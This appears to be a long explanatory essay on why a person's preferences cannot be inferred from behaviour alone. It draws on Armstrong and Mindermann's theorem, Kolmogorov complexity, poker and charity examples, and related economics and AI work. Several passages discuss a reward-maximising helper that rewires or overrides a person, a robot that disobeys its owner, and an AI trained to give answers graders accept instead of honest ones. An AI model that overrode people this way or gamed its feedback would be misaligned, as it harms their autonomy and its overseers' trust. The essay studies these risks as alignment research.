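In the button example, if the helper's use of X leads H to press B0 k times in ten turns, the helper's regret is 10 − k under R0 and k under R1. These sum to 10, so one of them is always at least 5, and no plan can guarantee less. Pressing X halfway through the ten turns gives a regret of exactly 5 under both, and tossing a coin to decide whether to press X at once or never gives an average of 5 under both. A helper that acts confidently on the wrong reading has a regret of 10, the largest possible.

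The bound describes the worst case, which may be unlikely. A helper that was 90% sure of R0 and gave R1 the other 10% would guard X and expect to lose only one point. But it could not get those odds from watching H. Both readings predict every press H makes, so if the odds were 9 to 1 before the first turn, they would still be 9 to 1 after ten million. In general,

P(π given R) = sum over all planners p of P(π given R and p) × P(p)

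The left side measures how well a reward function explains the behaviour, and to calculate it we must first decide how probable each planner is.

### Why new environments do not help

More data can resolve other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide these into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity concerns units and zero points. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because behaviour in one environment can be best under several quite different reward functions. A mouse that turns left towards cheese and away from water evidently prefers cheese to water, but an experimenter learns nothing about how much it likes a nest it could not reach.

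The experimenter can move the walls so that the mouse must choose between the cheese and the nest. Each new maze rules out more reward functions. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely needs only a few experiments to recover the reward function, apart from its units and zero point. The one exception is a mouse that, like Afriat's indifferent shopper, likes every outcome equally.

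Their proof assumes that the mouse acts optimally in every maze. Without that assumption, the experimenter can treat the maze's layout as part of the mouse's situation. The mouse's behaviour across all possible mazes is then a single policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. A mouse that perfectly minimises the negated reward will turn the same way in every possible maze as a mouse that perfectly maximises the original reward.

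An experimenter could give H control of X. If H never pressed it, H might be protecting itself from brain surgery. Or, if social obligations had been making H press B0, they might also be stopping it from pressing X, even though X would free it. The experiment is informative only if H's choices about X are freer than its choices about B0, and the experimenter would have to assume that.

The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) had already made a similar argument about people who never make mistakes. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, they point out that a person's well-being may depend on the options she had as well as the one she took. Like the donors at the door, someone who always shares when she can may be glad of the chance or may wish nobody had given it to her.

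The door-to-door experiment addressed this problem by letting people avoid the collector. Kőszegi and Rabin explain why choices between situations can also fail to reveal preferences. A woman might be happier in a house without sweets, yet never ask anyone to remove them, because asking would mean admitting that she can't resist them. She then behaves like someone who isn't tempted by sweets. Similarly, a householder who found ticking the opt-out box as unpleasant as refusing in person would have left it blank, and DellaVigna and colleagues would have counted her as someone who did not mind the visit.

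### When a helper overrides what a person wants

Software that chooses advertisements may show people manipulative ones and then treat their purchases as evidence that they like the product. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use planners and reward functions to describe this mistake and more extreme versions of it, involving drug injections and forced brain surgery. The helper in their model makes a single decision, either to leave a person alone or to turn her into someone who perfectly pursues any reward function the helper chooses.

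Her policy includes what she would do after such treatment, so any explanation of her behaviour must cover that. If she was rational beforehand, three explanations fit. She may be rational throughout and sincerely want the new thing, like H with R2. She may still want what she always wanted but now act against it, like H with R0. Or the treatment may have taken away her ability to choose while, by coincidence, making her do exactly what she would now have wanted.

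Armstrong and Mindermann say that, according to a given planner-reward pair, an action *overrides* a person's preferences if it puts her in a situation where her own policy causes high regret. Under R0, pressing X at once loses H ten points, so it is an override. Under R2, it loses H nothing. Under R1, leaving X alone loses H ten points, so the helper overrides H's preferences by doing nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept this last result, odd as it is. Their model has no neutral starting point, so a helper that fails to make a person perfectly rational counts as overriding her. They acknowledge that the model does not yet represent mental integrity or self-determination. Most people would distinguish drugging a woman for her own good from letting her make her own mistakes, but the definition compares only how much reward she ends up with.

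A helper that only maximises a person's reward therefore has a reason to take control. Suppose a woman's mistakes leave her with 7 points of reward out of a possible 10. A helper that knew her reward function exactly could get her the other 3 by replacing her judgement with perfect planning.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their conclusion "the darker side of that argument", referring to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). That earlier paper proved a milder result about a robot that takes orders and works out from them what its owner wants. The best such robot obeys every order if and only if the owner is perfectly rational. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying.

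The robot gains only if it has the right model of its owner. Milli and colleagues warn that a robot whose model omits something she cares about will disobey too often, and may do worse than one that simply follows orders. They also found that a robot using a standard method of estimation should almost always obey the first order it receives, so if it would often refuse that order, its model has probably left something out. No such check can detect a model with the signs reversed, because that model predicts exactly the same orders as the correct one.

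Even a perfectly rational person may not be safe. Suppose she scores 10 when left alone. The helper could rewire her to want something very easy to get, worth 200 points by the new reward function, while her new behaviour still earned 9 by the old one. The helper is 99% sure that this would override her preferences, but gives a 1% chance to the explanation that she would sincerely want the new thing. From rewiring her it expects

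0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91

which is more than 10, so it goes ahead. Armstrong discusses this danger in *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* (2017), named after a puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates a decision. He suggests dividing each reward function by the most that the helper could earn from it. In this example that would protect the woman, since rewiring her would be worth about 0.90 and leaving her alone about 0.99. But he was not sure that the correction would always work.

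Deciding in advance how a helper should treat changing preferences has proved difficult too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of how an AI system should serve someone whose preferences it can influence. Each definition either tends to permit influence that people would not want or makes the system too cautious.

### What the theorem leaves open

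Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns which explanations are possible and doesn't address which are likely. It does not show that people have no preferences, or that the woman at the door is as likely to loathe the hospital as to like it. Behaviour is still useful evidence. When H first presses B1, an observer can rule out the combination of a rational planner and a wish to press only B0, but he can't rule out either part alone. If he has independent grounds for choosing a planner, he can learn a great deal about the reward function. He doesn't need a reward function if he only wants to predict what H will do next.

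Asking people what they want does not escape the theorem, because speech is behaviour too. If H could talk and said it wanted B0, its planner would have produced those words along with the presses. An observer can still use its words if he assumes that people's statements usually match their preferences. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah similarly suggests assuming that people's words and actions should mostly point to the same preferences, with rules for cases where they conflict. He also notes that people seem to have little trouble telling someone who pursues a goal from someone who perfectly avoids it, and suggests that they may be born with assumptions that make this possible.

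Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone cannot establish. They see "no reason for despair", because there are many options between assuming that people are perfectly rational and assuming nothing. But even a modest, plausible assumption can mislead, such as that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. This excludes the perfect minimiser. But when X is pressed halfway through, H scores 5 by both R0 and R1, the average for random pressing, and scores higher only by R2. An observer relying on this assumption would conclude that X changes what H enjoys, even if X was really brain surgery.

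A well-chosen assumption, however, lets an observer learn about a person's mistakes and preferences together. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a woman who bets on coin tosses. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three tails she does the reverse, and with no earlier tosses she takes whichever bet has the larger stakes. If the coin does not affect how much she values money, she must believe that a run of one side makes the other more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

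Now suppose the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she can choose between two bets on the next toss. The first gives her five oranges for heads and five apples for tails, and the second gives her four apples for heads and four oranges for tails. She chooses the second. Because she expects tails, she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges, so she must like oranges better. An observer who thought she understood coins would be baffled by her choice.

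The bets also fit a rational woman who enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin reject this explanation because the gambler's fallacy lets them predict what she will do in new situations, whereas they would have to invent a taste for particular bets afterwards to fit each one. Such judgements are harder when the mistake is less obvious. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of identifying mistakes in experiments on risky choices: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is clearly a mistake. The methods identified different choices as mistakes and had conflicting implications for how much risk people really want to take.

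## A complete record of one person's behaviour: why the simplest explanation does not help

A woman gives money when a charity collector asks at her door, goes out when a flyer announces his visit, and throws away the charity's letters. Suppose someone had a table listing what she would do after any possible sequence of experiences. The AI researcher Paul Christiano asks what an analyst with this table and unlimited computing power could conclude about what she wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the usual limits on data and computing power and because even a rough answer would do, but he considers it wide open.

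The table would be enough to predict or imitate her, but a helper meant to do better than she does must also know which of her actions are mistakes. Machine-learning researchers usually prefer the more accurate of two models, but here they can't use accuracy to choose, because every explanation that reproduces the table is perfectly accurate. Christiano accepts that simple models of human error work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

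*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) uses a simulation to illustrate why it matters to separate preferences from mistakes. Each day a recommendation system picked one of 1,000 videos for a simulated user. Her chance of finishing it depended equally on how well it matched her preferences and on how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, matched her weaknesses. When a system that knew both picked the video she was most likely to finish, she finished 77% of its choices but ended up 2.4 points worse off on average than if she had done something else. When a system with the same knowledge picked the video closest to her preferences, she finished only 46% of its choices but was about 3 points better off. The researchers had labelled each trait as a preference or a weakness when they wrote the simulation, but a table of behaviour has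 no such labels.

### Measuring simplicity

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. For example, countless curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but a scientist will choose the line. An analyst could likewise pick the simplest planner-reward pair that reproduces the woman's table.

To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann used *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because the program has to contain more or less the whole list. The length depends on the programming language, so K_L(x) denotes the complexity of an object x in language L, shortened to K(x) when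 the language is clear.

An analyst can turn complexity into probability by giving each explanation a starting weight of

2^(−K)

where K is its complexity in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight. Reading the table doesn't change the odds between explanations that fit it, so the choice between them rests entirely on their lengths.

### Three explanations that fit perfectly

Three rows are enough to show what goes wrong.

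| What happens | What the woman does | What else she could do |
|---|---|---|
| A collector asks at the door | Gives | Refuses |
| A flyer announces a collector | Goes out | Stays in |
| A letter asks for money | Throws it away | Sends a cheque |

A sensible reading is that she would rather keep her money but cannot bring herself to refuse someone in person. On this reading, her reward function counts money, and her planner picks the best option except when someone is standing in front of her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs, which they call degenerate, that reproduce any such table. The names in the next table are informal.

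| Explanation | Reward for what she does | Reward for the alternative | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-follower | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and copies the table |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward |

A helper can neither please nor harm the rule-follower, who wants nothing. It can do no more for the greedy woman, who already gets all she wants. It should make the anti-greedy woman stay at home for collectors, refuse them when they come, and answer their letters with cheques.

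A similar explanation to the greedy one appears in practical work. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that, if people plan as maximum-entropy agents do, the logarithm of their observed choice probabilities is a reward function that explains their choices. Suppose the woman gives to 88% of collectors. Rewards of −0.13 for giving and −2.12 for refusing reproduce this rate, because their exponentials are 0.88 and 0.12. The exponentials in every situation add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so under this explanation every future situation has a value of zero to her and she chooses as if she never thinks ahead.

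If she really is a maximum-entropy agent, this reward function differs from her true one only by potential shaping, and it ranks policies correctly in the environment where she made the choices. But it would fit her behaviour just as perfectly if she weren't a maximum-entropy agent, so the fit is no evidence that she is one.

### Six short steps

Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs are also simple, by building them from any other explanation in a few short steps. They use six basic operations:

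| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A planner p | The pair (p, 0), with zero reward everywhere |
| f₂ | A reward function R | The pair of the greedy planner and R |
| f₃ | A pair (p, R) | The policy p(R) |
| f₄ | A pair (p, R) | The pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | A policy π | The planner that always produces π |
| f₆ | A policy π | The reward function that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise |

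Operation f₃ takes any explanation of the woman, such as the sensible one, and applies its planner to its reward function, which gives back her table. Applying f₅ and then f₁ to the table produces the rule-follower. Applying f₆ and then f₂ to the table produces the greedy explanation, and f₄ turns that into the anti-greedy one. Applying f₄ directly to the sensible explanation reverses the signs of its planner and reward function, as in the example of the three buttons.

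A programmer could write each operation in a few lines. The greedy planner, for instance, needs only a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions and remembers the highest. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of these four constructions adds more than c bits to the complexity of any pair:

K(new pair) ≤ K(original pair) + c

Their Proposition 7 follows because a program can print any degenerate pair by first generating the simplest pair that fits the woman's table and then applying the operations. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest pair. If the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and c is 100, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,100.

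Proposition 8 shows that the sensible pair and its reversal differ in length by at most c bits, because reversing the signs adds at most c bits and reversing them again restores the original.

### How much can hide in a constant

The weights depend on the absolute difference between the lengths, so a hundred bits matters even when the explanations are a million bits long. An explanation that is 3 bits longer than another starts out 8 times less probable, one that is 10 bits longer about 1,000 times less probable, and one that is 100 bits longer about 10³⁰ times less probable. Proposition 7 is therefore consistent with the simplest explanation being almost certain and the degenerate ones almost impossible.

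A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 submission to the NeurIPS conference raised this problem, pointing out that the constant c could be large and that its effect was exponential. The reviewer asked for an upper limit on c. The published paper gives none and says only that a reasonable language is one for which c seems intuitively low enough.

The constant matters less for the reversal, which adds only a couple of minus signs. Even if those minus signs took 10 bits and made the sensible pair 1,000 times more probable, the margin would come from how minus signs are written in the language, not from the woman's behaviour. In another language, the reversal could be more probable. Engineers often write programs that minimise losses, and a short program of that kind might describe the woman as keeping her losses low. If an analyst read the losses as rewards, the same program would describe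 someone who gets as little of what she wants as possible.

Physicists could also put two errors that cancel into a law of nature, but they needn't worry about this because the altered law predicts the same experimental results. A helper, however, takes the reward function out of the pair and pursues it with its own planner, so the two minus signs no longer cancel.

### The part that nobody has proved

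Both propositions can hold even if the sensible pair is the simplest explanation. The shortest program for the woman's table might compute what she wants and then apply her biases. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because the shortest way to write them would be to include the sensible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, Conjecture 9, which says that in a reasonable language the complexity of a sensible pair is not close to the minimum. A pair is sensible (their word is "reasonable") if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational. They can't define this precisely, because a precise definition would probably solve the whole problem, so they offer three informal arguments for the conjecture.

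They begin with how complicated human biases are. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that what people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, after the researchers had drawn their attention to those digits. A sensible explanation must say how strong this bias is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the woman's table already records what she would pay for chocolate and wine after thinking of any number, so the table must be complicated too. To support the conjecture, they must show that the sensible pair is more complicated than the shortest way of producing the table, and a long list of biases doesn't show that.

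Their next argument is more relevant, because it concerns what an analyst would have to add to the table. People disagree about which behaviour is rational. The psychologist Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard rule of decision theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. People also assess their own values differently when the order of survey questions changes. If 1,024 equally simple pairs fit the woman's table and each seems sensible to somebody, an analyst needs another 10 bits to specify one of them.

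But ten bits would still leave the sensible pair close to the minimum, and nobody knows how many pairs there are to choose from. The disagreements may also give us reason to doubt that only one pair is correct. An Indian analyst and an American analyst could each arrive at a sensible account of the woman and, based on those accounts, recommend different kinds of help.

Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that philosophers have studied rationality for thousands of years, and economists have tried to derive preferences from choices, but neither group has found a simple method that works. They call this failure indicative but not a proof. It is weak evidence that no simple method exists, because none of these people had anything like a complete table of a person's behaviour, and because short programs can be very hard to find. For example, the digits of π look random to anyone who doesn't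 recognise them, but a short program can print as many of them as you like. No general method can find the shortest program for every object.

Another reason to expect the conjecture to be true is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may not contain anything that resembles a want. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A program that simulated these processes would produce the woman's table without separating what she wants from how she pursues it. An analyst would still have to decide which parts of the simulation to count as wants, and that decision could take many bits to write down.

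In the submitted version, Armstrong and Mindermann stated as a formal assumption that describing a person's policy together with her biases takes over 5C more bits than describing the policy alone, where C is the constant in their theorems. The reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified, but raised the paper's score after reading their reply. In the published version, they present the claim as a conjecture, which is a fair description.

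### The information argument

Gorman and Armstrong give a much shorter version of the reasoning. They treat the reward function R, the planner p and the policy π as unknowns, and measure an observer's uncertainty about them by their entropy, H. They then write

H(R, p) > H(π)

A person's wants and irrationalities together contain more information than her behaviour does. Even a complete record of her behaviour therefore leaves some of that information unknown, and an analyst has to supply the rest through normative assumptions.

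The inequality is not true in every case. A planner and a reward function together determine the policy, so

H(R, p) = H(π) + H(R, p given π)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the whole policy. The inequality is strict when this term is above zero; otherwise the two sides are equal. For example, suppose four pairs are equally likely. Two lead the woman to give at the door, and two lead her to refuse. The observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the pair and 1 bit about what she will do. After seeing her give, he still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the pair. If only one pair led to each policy, he could have identified the pair from her gift.

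Gorman and Armstrong also assume that anyone who knows the planner and the policy can work out the reward function. The inequality is then strict whenever the full record leaves some doubt about how rational the woman is. They acknowledge that the assumption does not hold for every formal definition of a planner. It fails for the rule-follower, whose planner produces the same behaviour whatever she wants. They set such cases aside by ignoring preferences that would not affect her actions in any circumstances.

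The argument explains why the table isn't enough to answer the question, but it doesn't prove Conjecture 9. Entropy measures how unsure an observer is across all the people he might be watching, while Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of one description. A more informative object doesn't always need a longer description. For example, 10¹⁰⁰ is much shorter than a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and it also shows a way to calculate the number, which the digits don't. Similarly, a sensible pair reveals more about the woman than her table does, but it could still be the shortest description of the table.

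### Changing the measure

A different measure of simplicity could favour the sensible pair. One could design a language in which that pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is enormously long. The mathematics allows this, because the complexities of an object in any two languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, and that program can be arbitrarily long. The language would not be c-reasonable for any small c, since reversing the signs of the pair written as "0" would give a pair with an enormously long description. More importantly, its designer would already have to know the sensible pair. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of which languages are natural for measuring complexity, so a subtler version of this trick could be hard to detect.

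Another idea is to penalise slow explanations as well as long ones. The greedy explanation looks vulnerable, because its planner checks the reward for every possible action, and each check means working out again what the woman would do. With ten possible actions, it does ten times the work. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind:

Kt = length of the planner's program + length of the reward's program + log(running time)

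KT = length of the planner's program + length of the reward's program + running time

Under Kt, ten times the computation adds only about 3.3 bits (with logarithms to base 2). Under KT the penalty can be large, but we can avoid it by changing the greedy planner slightly so that it reads the program that computes the reward. If the program has the form "work out what she would do, then give 1 for that action", the planner works out the action once and takes it, which is almost as fast as running the woman's policy on its own. Otherwise it searches as before. Either way, it makes the same choices as the original greedy planner. The rule-follower doesn't need this change, because its planner does not use the rewards.

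Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner does not help either. The rule-follower has the simplest possible reward function, so no limit on reward functions rules it out. The greedy and anti-greedy explanations have very simple planners, so no limit on planners rules them out.

Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the two halves should be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, since each puts nearly all its complexity into one half, but an analyst can mix them to balance the halves. For example, on weekdays the woman might follow the table without wanting anything, and at weekends she might want whatever she happens to do. If that puts too much complexity into the planner, another simple rule can divide her life differently. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason why a sensible pair would be simpler than such mixtures.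 They add that most people who proposed a balance had no principled reason to expect one and wanted to avoid the result.

An analyst could also ban the three degenerate pairs by name, which would take very few bits. But similar pairs would remain, such as one in which the woman is greedy and wants everything she does except on one Tuesday. Banning these too would take more and more information, until the list of exclusions amounted to a hand-written description of the sensible pair.

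### When most of the table is missing

Real analysts see behaviour in only some circumstances, never the complete table, and one reason to infer preferences is to predict what people will do in other circumstances. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate had varied too little for anyone to learn from past data what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the existing tax, then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide pollution.

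The greedy explanation would not help predict how drivers would respond to a new tax, because it gives a reward of 1 to whatever drivers do, and nobody knows what they would do under the tax. The Danish estimates avoid this problem because they are based on the assumption that drivers choose what is best for them, given their beliefs about the future.

Even that assumption does not always make behaviour predictable. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI system whose goal is known and which always chooses what it believes will best achieve it. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer does not know only what the system believes about the world's underlying mechanisms. They ask whether the observer can rule out any of the system's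 decisions in a new environment.

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, so that as many patients as possible do well. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Two of the types have a certain level of blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that fit everything the observer has seen but make different predictions about these new patients.

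| Share of patients who do well | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI will choose B for the new patients if it believes the first model, and A if it believes the second. Both kinds of AI have always chosen B until now, so an observer can't tell which kind he has been watching.

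Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when he can rule out a decision. The test compares the worst possible result of one treatment with the best possible result of the other. In the example, 40% of the original patients already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. All of them did well on B, and half did well on A. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure. At worst, none of that 60% would do well on B, so B's overall success rate would be 40%. At best, all of them would do well on A, so A's rate would be 80%. A could therefore be better by as much as 40 percentage points. The same reasoning shows that B could be better by as much as 80 points, so he can't rule out either choice.

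The result changes if the new circumstances are close to the old ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 original patients already had that blood pressure, and that 80 of these would do well on B and 30 on A. Even if the other ten all did well on A and none did well on B, B would still be ahead by 80 to 40, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the range of possible decisions further. But if the AI learns only that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, and not what, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any decision.

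Even in the familiar environment, behaviour does not reveal all of an AI's beliefs. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the person would have fared equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never establish from behaviour alone that an AI believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair.

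These limits apply to an agent whose goal is known. Bellot and colleagues also consider a medical AI that pursues its own notion of health. When a patient does well by the official measure, the AI's notion agrees at least 90% of the time. In the worst case, treatment B is then 64 percentage points behind, up from 40. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's notion relates to the official measure, he can't rule anything out.

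Two goals can also lead to the same behaviour throughout training. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about these measurements, but not about whether the sun was shining. During training, an AI that reports what it believes may behave identically to one that gives whatever answer its developers would mark as correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest AI, even if the feedback is never wrong.

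Simplicity is more useful for filling gaps in a record than for interpreting a complete one, because we can check a prediction by observation. Suppose no charity has ever phoned the woman. If she finds it hard to refuse people face to face but easy to ignore a letter, an analyst might guess that the difficulty of refusing a phone call would fall somewhere in between, and he could find out by waiting for one. But whatever she did on the phone would add a row to her table, and the greedy explanation would fit that row too.

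## Alice's poker hand: what could settle a person's motive

Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold 'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two kings, which gives her a full house of three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. Given the cards Alice can see, he could hold any of 990 pairs, and only one of them is the two tens. But he has been playing with great confidence. Alice can call, matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold, giving up the hand. She calls.

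Armstrong and Mindermann use this hand to show that the same action can come from opposite motives. Alice may want money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Folding would give him the pot, but calling and losing would give him more. Her best move therefore depends on what she wants and what she thinks he holds.

| | Thinks Bob has a weaker hand | Thinks Bob has the tens |
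|---|---|---|
| Wants money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

Her call rules out two of the four combinations of motive and belief, but leaves both motives and both beliefs possible. Both remaining combinations describe a believable person, unlike an agent that always picks its worst option. Asking her might not help, because she has reasons to lie. Admitting her attraction could spoil her chances with Bob, and a poker player gains nothing by explaining how she reads her opponents.

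An analyst who thinks Alice is good at judging odds should favour money as her motive. Bob's confident play would have to be almost 1,000 times more likely with the tens than without them to make it more likely than not that he has them. But this conclusion assumes that Alice's planner judges odds well, and many poker players trust their reading of an opponent's face over the odds.

### Two programs that both call

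Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how Alice reaches her decision. They write two short programs that she might be running.

| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | Her cards and the shared cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Estimate in this hand | High | Low |
| Calls if the estimate is | Above 50% | Below 50% |
| Action in this hand | Calls | Calls |

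Anyone who could read the program would seem to know what Alice wants. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which applies to an observer who knows everything a person would do but nothing about how she decides.

Watching more hands would tell the two programs apart. If Alice had hopeless cards and Bob looked confident, the program for money would fold and the program for love would call. But an analyst could still reverse the motive in either program, without changing any of its actions, by changing what its variables mean.

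The same instructions in the program for love can describe Alice trying to lose or trying to win, depending on how one number is labelled. The program computes this number from Bob's behaviour, giving a low value when he looks confident, and calls when the number is low. If the number is Alice's chance of winning, she is calling in order to lose. But if she thinks Bob is a bluffer who looks confident when his cards are poor, the number could be her estimate of how strong his hand is, in which case she is calling in order to win.

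*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* describes evidence that could justify labelling a number as Alice's chance of winning or as the strength of Bob's hand. Suppose Bob looks confident and then turns over a strong hand. The next time he looks confident, the number should be lower if it is Alice's chance of winning, but higher if it is the strength of his hand. If it is her chance of winning, it should also rise when she has better cards.

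These tests are less useful if Alice learns badly. In another example from the same post, she plays Codenames, a game in which Bob gives a one-word clue and she must guess which word he has in mind. He says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin", and she picks "New York", perhaps because it is on the coast. Each mistake makes her picture of his associations worse. Her guesses could also be explained by saying that she is trying to lose and has an excellent picture of what he does not mean. The post's answer is to look at what else this faulty picture is connected to. If it belongs to a larger model of Bob, which she uses whenever she sees him or thinks about him, she is probably trying to understand him and failing.

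For a real Alice, the analyst would need to find such parts in her brain. The post suggests that brain scans could help, since they partly show how the brain handles particular concepts. A commenter on a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, predicted that most neuroscientists would say their models and data were not good enough for this and were not improving very fast. The commenter also pointed out that Alice's brain contains a model of Bob, including what Bob wants. An analyst who found a wish for Bob to win would have to work out whether this was Alice's own wish or her idea of his.

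### How people read each other

People work out each other's motives every day without brain scans, and they are often right. Alice's friends would soon know whether she wanted Bob or his money from how she responded when he flirted, what she confided in them, and what she did if she glimpsed his cards.

Armstrong accepts this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, but replies that Alice's friends are relying on assumptions they don't notice. Alice could want Bob and still act exactly as a money-seeker would in every situation. She would ignore his flirting, tell her friends he was dull, and call only when she expected to win. Her friends would never consider this explanation, because they assume that people who want someone don't behave that way. They need this assumption about how people plan before they can infer her motives from her behaviour. Because people's assumptions are so similar,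 Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, attributes the similarity to evolution. People understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, and this machinery varies little between people. Their goals and their ability to predict behaviour from goals evolved together, so the predictions are usually good. But the same machinery also leads people to confident answers where there is nothing to find, as when they applied it to the weather and concluded that the gods were angry.

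Armstrong was answering a reader called Veedrac, who accepted that simplicity can't separate a planner and reward function from their negatives, but thought it might still separate a real person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong replied that "Alice wants money" is a *stance*, a way of interpreting her that we choose for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world. Treating people as biased but well-meaning is easy for us because we already have the machinery for it, but treating everyone as perfectly rational might be simpler for a computer without that machinery.

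One objection is that this argument would also imply that computer files are not real. A physicist could predict everything a computer does from the movements of its electrons, without mentioning files. Many strange definitions of "file" would fit those movements, and physics gives no reason to prefer one. Yet there is a fact about whether a photograph is on someone's laptop, and it is useful to know. Values may likewise be missing from the most detailed description of a person and still be real at the level where we deal with her.

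The comparison with files is a good reason not to conclude that people have no preferences, but it still requires an assumption about what counts as a file. A workable rule is that files are whatever appears when you open the folder. For values, the rule might be that people's actions serve their values better than most other actions would. Armstrong could accept that rule as a useful choice and his critic could accept it as an obvious truth, and they would reach the same conclusions about Alice. They would be more likely to disagree about someone altered by drugs or surgery, because the rule has no long record of success with such people.

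There may also be a limit to how exact the answers can be. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that even if it is meaningful to say an agent has beliefs, several similar accounts of them may predict its behaviour equally well, with no fact about which is right. The problem is harder when we don't know the agent's goals either. We can be fairly sure that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so we can infer its beliefs from its actions. With Alice, as with a language model, we are unsure of both the goal and the belief.

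### Charity, and the gap between is and ought

The philosopher Donald Davidson faced a similar problem with language. Someone interpreting an unknown language must work out what a speaker means and what she believes at the same time. If the speaker points at a rabbit and says something, she may be saying that it is a rabbit, or she may believe it is a hare and be saying that. Davidson's answer was the *principle of charity*, which is that the interpreter should assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and fit together sensibly. He thought that without this assumption there would be no reason to credit her with beliefs at all.

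Psychologists make a similar assumption in *inverse planning*, which *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes as inferring the beliefs and desires that make someone's behaviour rational. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which Armstrong quotes, uses the same idea for prediction. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly.

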